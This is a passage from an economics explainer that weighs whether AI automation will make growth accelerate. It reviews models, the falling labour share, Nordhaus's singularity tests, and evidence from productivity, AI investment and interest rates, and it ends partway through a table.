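The two sides disagree mainly about how quickly machines will take over the remaining tasks that growth needs. They also use different elasticities. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 because most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are low, and the elasticity between tasks should be lower still. When wages rise, firms can replace people with machines within a task even if they can't replace one task with another. Other models of AI and growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which uses 0.61. Those values also come from studies of capital and labour, so nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly.

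The historical record limits which combinations of elasticity and automation rate are plausible. If machines took over 1.7% of people's tasks each year, an elasticity of 0.61 would imply that automation alone added more than 4% a year to labour-augmenting productivity, which grew by only 2.3%. Everything else, including people's own skill at their tasks, would have had to get worse by about 2% a year. The higher elasticity is therefore plausible only if past automation was slower than Jones and Tonetti estimate.

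Their data show no general acceleration so far. The rate at which machines take over tasks in private business has been fairly stable since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000. In the software industry, the rate has risen substantially, to more than 4% a year. But the data for software and most other industries end in 2017, and those for private business end in 2023, so they contain little or nothing about recent AI.

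Bayesian Investor relies on newer evidence, mainly METR's finding that AI systems can complete longer and longer tasks. That is good evidence of faster automation in programming and similar work. He then assumes physical work will follow, because robots now mostly need more data, more computing power and ordinary engineering. This is the weakest step in his argument. Success at computer tasks doesn't show that a robot could rewire an old building, one of the jobs Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades.

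Jones describes two cases that show how long it can take to automate the last tasks in a job. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency, in 2005, and more than 20 years later the technology is still spreading. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because the job includes much besides reading scans.

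These cases count against the assumption that machines take over a whole job soon after they master its best-known task. They are weaker evidence about the future, because engineers built each system for a single purpose. A general-purpose robot that could learn a new job in weeks would remove many weak links at once. Bayesian Investor expects such robots by about 2030 and thinks that limits such as energy supply would then constrain growth.

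## Could saving, demand or physical limits stop the acceleration?

Even if machines could do every job, people would have to pay to build them and buy what they made. The machines would also need land, energy and factories. A shortfall in any of these could break the feedback loop between output and investment, though too little saving or spending would probably only slow it. Physical limits would eventually end the loop, but possibly after output had multiplied many times.

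### Would people invest enough?

Saving is the part of income that people invest instead of consuming. In the earlier example, where machines can replace anyone and produce $1 a year for each dollar they cost, growth was 15% with a saving rate of 20%, but it would be zero with a saving rate of 5%.

Automation could raise or lower saving, as Trammell and Korinek explain. Andrew Berg and two co-authors stress that people who live mainly off capital currently save more of their income than people who live off wages, so a falling labour share should raise saving. Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff, Seth Benzell and others have studied economies in which retirees own most of the capital and spend what they have, while the young save out of their wages. If machines lower wages, the young save less and the next generation starts with less capital.

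Trammell and Korinek argue that saving can't fall fast enough to prevent acceleration if machines keep improving. An investor who gives up a dollar of consumption today gets it back later with interest. This is worth doing until the investor expects to be so much richer later that the additional dollars will hardly matter. Economists express the balance as

growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / η,

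where η measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. At an η of 2, doubling a person's consumption makes the next dollar worth a quarter as much to them. At an η of 5, it makes it worth a thirty-second as much.

When machines can replace any worker, the interest rate equals what a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, minus wear. This rate doesn't fall as machines accumulate, and rises as they improve. The table assumes that people discount the future at 3% a year and that machines wear out at 5% a year. Each cell gives the growth rate, then the saving rate people would choose.

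| Yearly output of machines worth $1 | η = 2 | η = 5 | η = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 21%; 52% | 8%; 27% | 4%; 18% |
| $1 | 46%; 51% | 18%; 23% | 9%; 14% |
| $2 | 96%; 51% | 38%; 22% | 19%; 12% |

The saving rate falls as machines improve, but never below 1/η, so growth keeps rising in every column.

The argument fails if η rises without limit as people get richer, meaning they come close to having all they want. Suppose satisfaction has a ceiling and η rises in proportion to consumption. If machines then improved by 2% a year, consumption would eventually grow by only about 2% a year, however productive the machines were.

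The equation also describes one investor over time. It doesn't apply to an economy in which everybody spends their capital before they die, because wages would then have to fund all new saving. But a minority of families who pass on their capital would be enough to restart the loop. Suppose machines produce $1 a year per dollar of capital, a tenth of capital belongs to families who save 30% of their income, and everyone else saves 10%. Those families would own 45% of all capital after ten years and 86% after twenty, and the average saving rate would rise from 12% to 27% over the twenty years.

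How much saving would be enough? Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked this out for growth of 30% a year, the level that they call explosive. In their simplest model technology stands still, and investment buys ordinary equipment and AI workers. The saving rate has to be at least

(cost of an AI worker / $150,000)^0.7.

They put the cost at about $15,000, the 2023 price of enough computing power to match a rough estimate of the human brain's. The required saving rate is then 20%, in line with past rates in Western countries and well below those of Japan, China and Singapore. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the robot bodies that physical work would need. Adding $20,000 for a body raises the required saving rate to 36%.

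Research needs investment too, and private firms may not want to provide it. An inventor profits from a better process only until somebody invents an even better one. If automated laboratories produced improvements every few months, each improvement would earn money for only a few months, so firms would fund less research. Trammell and Korinek discuss models in which this weaker incentive limits technology to a steady rate of progress, even when research is fully automated. That would rule out explosive growth, but output growth would still accelerate if machines did all the production and kept improving at that steady rate.

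### The dispute over who ends up owning the machines

The thrifty families in the example are central to a debate about inequality. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because additional capital lowered returns and raised wages. After full automation, they think, it would no longer do so, and almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition and saved the most, or to their heirs.

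The gap in returns between large and small investors may also widen. The fastest-growing companies are often private, which shuts out small investors, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Concentrated ownership of this kind would help growth, because more income would go to people who reinvest it.

Trammell and Patel's remedy, a steep global tax on capital, would slow growth. They accept that taxing capital would do more economic harm than it does today, because capital accumulation would then set the growth rate. In the table's middle row with an η of 2, a 50% tax on investors' returns would cut growth from 46% to 22%. Growth would still accelerate as machines improved.

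Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), a newsletter post, objects to the prediction that capital will accumulate without limit. That would happen only if the return on one more machine stayed above depreciation plus the return savers require, forever. Rapid progress makes this harder because new machines make old ones obsolete. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% annual return, a machine has to earn 33% of its price each year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70 or 80%.

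Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than it looks. Suppose 5 of the 30 points are physical wear, and the other 25 arise because next year's machines do a third more for the same price. In the earlier example, a dollar's worth of machines produces 11 cents a year today. Within about four years, a dollar would buy machines that produce 33 cents a year. If progress stopped instead, obsolescence would stop too, and the hurdle would drop to 8%. The objection is much stronger if, as the post also mentions, land, energy or another input is scarce enough that each added machine produces less than the last.

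Economic Forces is more persuasive on taxes during the transition. While workers are still needed, savers who insist on a fixed return after tax would invest less if capital were taxed. Each worker would then have less equipment, and wages would fall. The post cites Basil Halperin's suggestion that governments could tax consumption or land instead. Trammell and Patel have since added that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue returned in equal payments, would not discourage saving in a fully automated economy, though it would not stop ownership from concentrating.

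### Lost wages and lost customers

Workers are also customers, so firms that replace them with AI may have too few buyers for their products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that firms automate too much because each ignores how its layoffs reduce other firms' sales.

For example, 100 firms might each replace a worker paid $10 with AI that costs $4. Each worker used to spend $8, spread evenly over the 100 firms. A firm that does this alone saves $6 and loses 8 cents of sales. If all 100 do it, each loses $8 of sales and ends up $2 worse off, assuming it can't cut its other costs. According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, a planner who cared only about profits would therefore limit automation.

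The result depends on what happens to the $4. If the owners of the AI company spend it at the same firms, each firm loses only $4 of sales and comes out $2 ahead. A shortfall can therefore last only if the people who gain from automation leave part of their income unspent and uninvested.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) describes how this could turn into a recession. Firms that lose sales automate more to cut costs, which reduces wages and sales again. The problem is worse because AI is especially good at the work of high earners, who account for much of consumer spending. The study presents this as a stress test of rapid adoption. The spiral weakens if the government makes up for the lost wages with transfers.

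Most growth models can't test the objection because they assume it away. In Wossnig (2026), *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, for example, the economy always produces at capacity, and investment absorbs whatever people don't consume. This assumption is common for the long run, because a society that wants more machines can build them with the resources its consumers have freed, but it is a poor guide to any particular year.

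Weak demand is most likely when automation is cheap and needs little new equipment. Stevens found that firms replaced a dollar of freelance work with about 3 cents of AI. Demand then falls unless someone spends or invests the other 97 cents. Once machines can build machines at high returns, owners have good reason to invest that money in more machines. A shortage of customers could therefore cause a recession early in the transition and delay investment by some years. It would stop the acceleration permanently only if owners kept declining to spend or invest their income despite very high returns.

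### A taste for human-made goods

Customers might have plenty of money and still prefer to spend it on other people's work. A concert by human musicians is partly valuable because they are human, even if robots could play as well. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that a mild preference of this kind could keep the labour share high. His example is the formula

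satisfaction = 10·(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one, so people could live well without human services. But there are only so many people to provide them, whereas machine-made goods become so plentiful that nobody values another one much.

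The table holds human services at 1. The last column is for machine-made goods growing by 30% a year, and it weights each kind of good by its share of spending, as statisticians do.

| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services | Measured growth of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 27% |
| 3 | 20% | 24% |
| 5 | 52% | 14% |
| 8 | 93% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.4% |

Measured consumption would almost stop growing even though factory output was growing 30% a year. People would have nearly everything that machines could provide, so most measured consumption would be services from other people, such as concerts and conversation. GDP could grow faster than consumption because it also includes the new machines that owners build.

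Standard models leave out this possibility because they combine consumer goods and machines into a single output. If producing that output requires people, the supply of workers limits both. Trammell finds it implausible that customers would insist on human labour deep in the supply chain, so the number of machines could still grow without human workers.

He nevertheless expects the labour share to fall towards zero. One reason is that enjoying human services takes time. If other entertainment became far better, going to an ordinary concert would mean giving up a better evening elsewhere, and some people would not go even if the ticket were free. Things other than human services may also stay scarce or keep their value, such as land, or weapons that are useful only if a country has more than its rivals.

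His main reason is that inventors keep finding new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend everything else on songs. Instead, people got cars and telephones. Similarly, many people are attached to Coca-Cola's original drink, but its share of American soda sales has fallen from over half in 1940 to under a fifth because rivals kept introducing alternatives.

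Joachim Hubmer's 2023 study of the United States, which Forethought describes, is better evidence than these analogies. It found that richer Americans spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, but that the labour share still fell as the country got richer, because new technology created more uses for capital. Hubmer's data come from a period in which machines could not do most human work, so they can't show how much people would pay for a human to do a job that a machine could also do. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector currently makes up 1.1% of American GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6%.

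### Land, energy and other things in fixed supply

A country can't build more land the way it builds machines. How much this limits growth depends on whether an economy with far more machines would also need more land.

In the milder case, the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is one. The earlier example, in which 95% of income went to machines, assumed this. Growth in that example was steady, but more than ten times as fast as with capital's present share. Each round of the loop is slightly weaker than the one before because adding machines leaves less land for each one. Less than 5% of income goes to natural resources today, and Trammell and Korinek find no clear sign that this share is rising.

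Automated research could make growth explosive again. By the condition given earlier, capital's exponent in research has to exceed β times the share of income that doesn't go to machines. If machines did all the production, that share would be land's 5%, so with β at 3.1 the exponent would have to exceed 0.155. Davidson and colleagues use 0.1 for today's mostly human research, so a modest amount of automated research would be enough to outweigh the drag from land.

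Natural resources could impose a hard limit if they are gross complements to machines. They would then take a growing share of income as machines multiply, and output would eventually grow no faster than the economy learns to use resources more sparingly. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and a starting resource share of 5%, output could rise at most 20-fold without such improvements. If research were fully automated, Trammell and Korinek's condition implies that growth would accelerate until the resource share reached about 32%, and then begin to slow.

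No physical limit is close at today's level of output. Sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as the world uses it. The rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in the earth's crust at low concentrations, so with enough energy people could keep extracting them.

But fast growth would use up the margin quickly. If energy use rose in step with output, it would reach the whole supply of sunlight in about 430 years at 2% annual growth, about 90 years at 10%, and 33 years at 30%. Well before then, the economy would have to use energy much more efficiently or find a source other than sunlight.

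Speed also matters because energy is harder to replace in the short run. Studies cited by Trammell and Korinek estimate that its elasticity of substitution is well below one over short periods and considerably higher over long ones, since people need time to design and install equipment that uses less energy. An economy that doubled every two or three years might not allow enough time for this, so scarce energy could slow explosive growth long before the planet's energy ran out.

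### How fast an economy can build

Power stations, chip factories and robots take years to build, whereas an AI system can copy itself in minutes. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build their model around this difference. They divide production into intelligence, meaning anything people or AI can do remotely, and physical work, which needs a person or a machine on site. A school, for example, needs good teaching materials, but also classrooms and somebody to run the lesson.

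Kording and Marinescu set the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical inputs at 0.6, which puts a ceiling on output as long as the supply of physical inputs is fixed. If half of all spending initially goes to physical inputs, even unlimited intelligence would raise output only 2.8-fold. Faster AI progress would bring output close to this ceiling sooner but wouldn't raise the ceiling. If AI did all the intelligence work and its supply doubled every six months, output would get within 10% of the ceiling in about three years. With a doubling every two years, it would take about eleven.

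Reaching 90% of the ceiling in three years would mean average growth of more than 30% a year, which is explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. This explosive growth would then stop, and output would grow only as fast as the physical inputs. American capital input grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024.

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that that pace would continue. People invested that much when an additional machine needed a worker to run it. If AI could run the machines, each would earn more and firms would build more of them. Kording and Marinescu answer that physical equipment improves slowly. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. That is good evidence against a sudden jump in physical capacity, but it doesn't show that capacity would stay fixed for decades.

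Their evidence that intelligence already has diminishing returns is weaker. They point out that computers never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, and that in late 2024 generative AI saved American workers an average of 1.4% of their time. Both figures are for tools that helped people with part of their work, so we can infer little from them about systems that could do all of it.

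Construction delays lower the growth rate without stopping the feedback loop. Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, but the effect can be larger. One example is the economy in which machines can replace any worker, with a saving rate of 20%. Each dollar of machinery produces $1.75 a year, and 5% of machines wear out annually. Growth is 30% if new machines start work at once, 20% if they take two years on average, and 16% if they take four. With a two-year delay, each dollar of machinery would have to produce $2.80 a year to bring growth back to 30%.

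Computing capacity has grown much faster than the stock of other equipment. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for the past six years, according to estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite. If software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the chips that existed in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

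This expansion has been possible partly because chips started from a small base. American spending on information-processing equipment is still less than 2% of GDP. If it grew by 50% a year while GDP grew by 2%, it would reach 20% of GDP within six years, about as much as a typical rich country invests in total. After that, spending on computing could keep growing that fast only if the rest of the economy grew faster too, or if people cut their consumption.

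Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines many of these limits in one simulation, which anyone can run online with their own assumptions. Spending on chips and research increases computing power, which lets AI take over more tasks. This raises output, which funds further spending. Computing and other capital both cost more per unit when built quickly, which favours spreading investment over time. Users can also set limits on energy and waste heat, add an input in fixed supply such as land, and choose whether displaced workers find other jobs or stop working.

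The model assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions to maximise consumption over time, so it has no recessions. By default, it also assumes that investors know exactly what AI will be able to do. These assumptions probably make growth faster than it would be in practice. Epoch AI offers an optional setting in which investors are uncertain, and expects it to produce more moderate investment. The model also leaves out all technological progress unrelated to AI, which makes growth slower. It is therefore more useful for comparing limits on growth than for predicting when growth will accelerate.

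Slow adoption could matter as much as slow construction. Kording and Marinescu cite a 2025 report in which 40% of firms had deployed general-purpose language models, but only 5% had succeeded with AI tools built for their own business. If firms take decades to reorganise around AI, output rises gradually even if the technology arrives suddenly. The delay would be shorter if new firms built around AI could take customers from slow ones, or if AI systems could do the reorganising themselves.

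### Regulation and distrust

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, and two of them concern what people allow machines to do. One is that governments could restrict the training or use of AI, as they restrict many other technologies. Erdil and Besiroglu take this more seriously than most other objections because it doesn't depend on any technical limit. But the restrictions would have to last, and to cover nearly every country, since a country that allowed AI could grow much faster than the rest. Enforcement would also get harder as better chips and algorithms made it cheaper to train a capable system.

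The other objection is that AI systems may not reliably do what their owners want. A firm that can't trust a system to run a factory will keep people in charge, even if the system can do the work. This could delay automation in the most valuable jobs, and a serious accident could lead governments to impose restrictions they had previously avoided.

Erdil and Besiroglu criticise many of the remaining objections for not giving numbers. Limits on land or energy mean that growth must eventually end, but they ask how much growth could happen first. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, but warn against putting much confidence in that estimate because it relies on growth models under conditions where nobody has tested them.

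## Does the falling labour share show that acceleration is coming?

The labour share in American nonfarm business fell from an average of about 62% in the 1990s to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. Even if automation had caused the whole fall, the growth models would predict only slightly faster growth. The labour share can also fall while growth slows, because growth depends on how fast machines improve as well as on how much work they do. Economists looking for signs of acceleration therefore also watch productivity, investment and interest rates.

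### The effect of a nine-point fall

The table applies two published formulas to a fall in the labour share from 62% to 53%. The first is the steady-growth formula, g = g_A/(1−α), with technology improving by 1% a year. The second is Davidson and colleagues' condition for explosive growth, which requires four effects of AI to add up to more than 1. The results are calculations from these formulas, not estimates by the economists who devised them.

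| Cause of the fall | Long-run growth per year | Contribution to the total of 1 needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| No fall (labour share still 62%) | 1.6% | 0 |
| AI took over the work | 1.9% | 0.15 |
| Ordinary machines took over the work | 1.9% | less than 0.01 |
| Firms earned more pure profit | 1.6% | 0 |

Automation on this scale would add less than 0.3 percentage points to long-run growth, and the economy would take decades to reach the new rate. If the labour share fell because profits rose, growth would not change, because capital's share of costs (α) would still be 38%.

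The 0.15 is the share of workers' former income that would now go to AI, or 9 percentage points out of 62. If ordinary machines did the work instead, AI's share of production would still be zero. The fall in the labour share would then matter only because the economy would gain slightly more from each improvement in technology. With AI doing 5% of general research, this gain adds about 0.004 to the total.

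AI can have caused at most the last 2 or 3 points of the fall, which would contribute about 0.05. That happens to equal the share of production that AI does in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, where growth explodes within six years. The labour share is therefore consistent with that simulation, but it isn't evidence for it, because the simulation's main assumption is that AI does all software research.

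Research laboratories are too small for their automation to show up in the national labour share. Suppose chip researchers earn 0.1% of national income and AI takes over 20% of their work. In the model, that alone brings the economy to the threshold for explosive growth. The labour share would fall by only 0.02 percentage points, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises its estimate of the share by half a point between releases.

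### Why heavy automation can leave the labour share unchanged

Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu published a model in 2024 in which automation and better machines push the labour share in opposite directions. When machines take over a task, the income from it passes from workers to the machines' owners. When machines improve at tasks they already do, spending shifts towards the work that people still do, as in Baumol's cost disease, and the labour share rises. Jones and Tonetti explain that the two effects can balance, so growth and the labour share both stay constant while automation continues.

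A simplified economy shows the size of the two effects. All tasks matter equally, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and the workforce is constant. The division of income is then

capital income / labour income = (f/(1−f))² × L/M,

where f is the share of tasks that machines do, L is the amount of work people can do, and M is the amount of work the machines can do.

| What changes | Tasks done by machines | Machines' capacity, M | Labour share | Output |
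|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 1 | 62% | – |
| Automation only | 60% | 1 | 42% | +6% |
| Better machines only | 50% | 2.25 times | 79% | +27% |
| Both | 60% | 2.25 times | 62% | +56% |
| Both, with slower improvement | 60% | 1.55 times | 53% | +33% |

Output rises most in the row where the labour share doesn't change. In the bottom row, automation spreads just as far, but the labour share falls to 53% because the machines improve less. Between these two rows, the falling labour share goes with slower growth.

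Something like this may have happened in American manufacturing. According to Jones and Tonetti, Jones and Liu found that the average productivity of machines at a given task has grown little since 1960. Jones and Tonetti's own study of private business finds that machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers. Jones and Liu hold workers' productivity constant and attribute all growth to automation and better machines, whereas Jones and Tonetti allow for other sources of growth but rely on an AI model's estimates of how far automation has spread. Economists can't tell how much automation the falling labour share represents until they settle how fast machines have improved.

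The labour share's future path is just as ambiguous a sign of acceleration. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth can speed up while the labour share stays near 63%, or slow while the labour share rises towards 100%.

The speed of the fall is better evidence about whether acceleration is coming than its direction. In the earlier example where machines could replace anyone and their output doubled every five years, the labour share fell by more than 3 percentage points a year over the first decade. The American labour share has fallen by about 0.4 points a year since 2000 and by 0.9 points over the past year.

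### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, a Nobel Prize-winning economist at Yale, proposed a broader set of tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; revised journal version 2021). He defines a singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year.

His model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. Information capital improves quickly, while labour doesn't improve. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, firms use more and more information capital, its share of income approaches 100%, and growth accelerates without limit. In his example, where the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by 10% a year, growth becomes enormous after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, reaching 200% a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income is vanishing.

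Nordhaus derived six tests from the model and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Test | Result | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Is the elasticity between capital and labour above one? | Ambiguous | Close to one |
| Is productivity growth rising? | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Positive | Up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
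| Is capital growing ever faster relative to output? | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Is information capital a growing share of all capital? | Positive | Yes, but computers' share had recently declined |
| Are statistics hiding rapid productivity growth? | Negative | No surge in the industries that use computers |

The last test checks whether official figures miss much of the benefit of digital technology, as some economists think. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics record, the industries that use them would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

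He also tested whether consumers were moving their spending towards goods whose prices fall quickly, which would raise growth. Across 89 categories of consumption since 1929, consumers tended to move their spending away from such goods, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology was an exception, as its share of spending rose even as its prices fell.

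Even the two positive tests put the singularity far away. In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. If the share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The 20% growth rate depends on his assumption that capital improves by 10% a year. In the steady-growth formula, a capital share of 80% gives only 5% growth if technology improves by 1% a year.

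More recent data haven't brought that date much closer. Nordhaus's trend implied that capital's share would rise by about 5 points between 2015 and 2026. If all income that doesn't go to labour is counted as capital's, the share has risen by 3 to 5 points, from a typical 42–44% in the years after the 2009 recession to 47%. The record low in the labour share is therefore roughly what one would expect if capital's share were on course to reach 80% near the end of the century. If the past year's pace of 0.9 points continued, capital's share would reach 80% in about 37 years, but rising oil prices and AI suppliers' profits may both have made that year unusual.

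Economists have since questioned two of the tests. In the model from *Data-Driven Automation*, where machines learn from data, growth can become explosive even though capital and labour are gross complements at every moment. More data or more capital alone would raise output only up to a limit, but each makes the other more useful, and increasing both removes the limit. The elasticity test could stay negative in such an economy until very late.

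The other doubtful test is the ratio of capital to output. Nordhaus expected this ratio to rise as information capital accumulated. But if machines can replace anyone, fast growth requires high output per machine, which means a low ratio of capital to output. In the earlier example with 15% growth, capital was worth one year of output, compared with about three years today. The ratio would eventually fall in an economy heading towards that state.

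### The same signs in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps a version of these tests up to date. The team includes Philip Trammell, so the project shares the assumptions of his growth models. The team dropped the elasticity test because estimates are hard to keep current, and the capital-to-output ratio because it could rise or fall. They added measures of energy use, interest rates and supply chains. These were the ratings on 1 July 2026.

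| Evidence of a transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | 10-year real interest rate; computers and similar equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
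| Contradictory | None |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". Half of the indicators give mild or strong evidence, but this is less striking than it looks. The lab fits a trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019, then simulates the range of values that chance could produce if the indicator had stayed at its 2010 trend level. A reading above 80% of the simulated values counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% counts as strong.

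An indicator can therefore earn a "strong" rating just by continuing an old trend, and the lab says that both indicators with this rating are doing so. Capital's share earned its rating because it is well above its 2010 level, not because it has started to rise faster. Computers and similar equipment have only regained the share of business equipment they had in the early 2000s, before the long decline that Nordhaus noticed.

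The supply-chain measure is more useful for detecting a feedback loop. It adds up how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital, both at the firm that makes it and throughout the firm's supply chain. For example, the maker of a $100 phone might pay $30 to workers, $20 to owners and $50 for parts. If half of the $50 goes to owners further up the chain, capital's share is 45%. A share of 100% would mean machines were making more machines without human labour.

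For electronics, this share is flat or slightly falling. The highest share in any industry is below the level it reached earlier this century. This measure counts pure profits as capital income, so even a rising share could reflect higher profits rather than more automation. But the lack of any rise suggests that producing computers still depends on people about as much as it did before the AI boom.

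### Productivity growth

If machines were increasingly replacing labour, output per hour would grow faster and faster. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019.

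Output per hour is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the old pace. But productivity grew even faster from 1948 to 2013, at 2.5% a year. Growth has also slowed recently, from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, according to the Bureau's current estimates, as reported in the Polish financial newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*.

Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford lab's director, thinks an AI productivity revival has begun, but the lab's own productivity ratings are neutral. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives reasons for doubt. Only about 13% of working-age adults used AI every day, and generative AI was used in 5.7% of work hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. If people got 25% more done in those hours, output per hour across the economy would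 be about 1.4% higher, less than a third of the 5% gain. AI use has probably grown since, but the faster productivity growth started before these tools were available.

However, normal productivity growth doesn't rule out a later acceleration. The half-point rise by 2075 in the first of Jones and Tonetti's simulations would be impossible to see in a few years of data.

### AI investment

Investment in AI has grown much faster than productivity. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter put capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $380 billion in 2025, with forecasts of about twice as much in 2026. They argue that this spending reveals what the firms expect, because the firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match it.

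In their model, productivity booms are rare, and a boom has to raise productivity in the AI sector by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the investment projected through 2027. They then consider a two-year period in which another boom of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving each year.

A 2.7-fold gain in one sector raises total output by much less. If the sector makes up 2% of GDP and the elasticity of substitution between its output and everything else is 0.5, total output rises by 1.3%. It would rise by 14% if the sector made up 20% of GDP. The inference also assumes that the firms are well informed and investing to maximise their value. They could be too optimistic, or spending partly to keep up with one another.

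Spending on AI also adds less to American GDP than the headlines suggest. An imported server counts as investment, which raises GDP, and as an import, which lowers it by the same amount. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported servers, the project adds only $30 million to GDP during construction.

American net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from around $50 billion a year through 2023, according to figures that Roytburg cites. The 2026 rate is about 1.4% of American GDP. The servers can still raise output later, when companies use them. But the income from making them goes largely to other countries, so American statistics show only part of any loop in which income from machines funds more machines.

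The loop is also incomplete because AI companies still depend on outside investors for much of their money, so their spending could fall quickly if expected profits didn't arrive. Investment that kept growing and was funded by AI revenue would be better evidence of a feedback loop than investment alone.

### Interest rates

Investors who expected an acceleration should also demand higher interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, base this on the equation for saving from the previous section, which can be rearranged as

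interest rate = impatience + η × growth of consumption.

If impatience is 1% a year and η is 1, people who expect 2% growth will lend at a real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate of 3%. If they are certain that growth will be 30%, they will want 31%. The prospect of human extinction also raises the rate they want, because they might not live to spend their savings.

Chow and colleagues pointed out in an earlier post that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

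But low rates are also compatible with a modest chance of explosive growth. A bond that pays out in 30 years is still worth buying for the cases in which growth stays normal. If the chance of explosive growth or extinction is p, and the payment would be worth almost nothing in either case, the bond's price falls by the fraction p and its yearly return rises by −ln(1−p)/30.

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Largest possible rise in the 30-year real rate |
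|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 7.7 points |

These figures come from a simple application of the same theory, not from Chow and colleagues. They imply that interest rates would not be low if investors thought explosive growth was nearly certain. If investors gave it a 10 or 20% chance, the effect on interest rates would be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market.

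Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones, savings can become more valuable. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing in 20 years might save more now to afford it, which would hold interest rates down.

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gives a reason for interest rates to rise more than the simple equation suggests. In his model, the income that workers lose goes to the people who control AI systems, and each household's control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives. This makes wealth at that moment especially valuable, and interest rates rise substantially before any breakthrough. The size of the effect depends on how closely control of AI would follow wealth, which nobody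 knows.

The Stanford lab describes the 10-year real rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range. The rise could reflect expectations of faster growth, government borrowing, or technology firms competing for funds to build data centres. Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates whether or not they turn out to be profitable.

### What to watch

A fall in the labour share could come from higher profits, ordinary automation or the start of an acceleration, and the labour share alone can't show which. Other measures can distinguish these explanations, especially how fast automation is spreading and whether machines are doing the work of making and improving machines. The table lists what each explanation predicts. Its thresholds for research come from Davidson and colleagues' model and would be higher if weak links are important.

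| Observation | If profits explain the fall | If automation continues at its old pace | If growth is starting to accelerate | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of firms' costs | Steady | Steady or slowly falling | Likely to fall quickly at some point | Estimates conflict |
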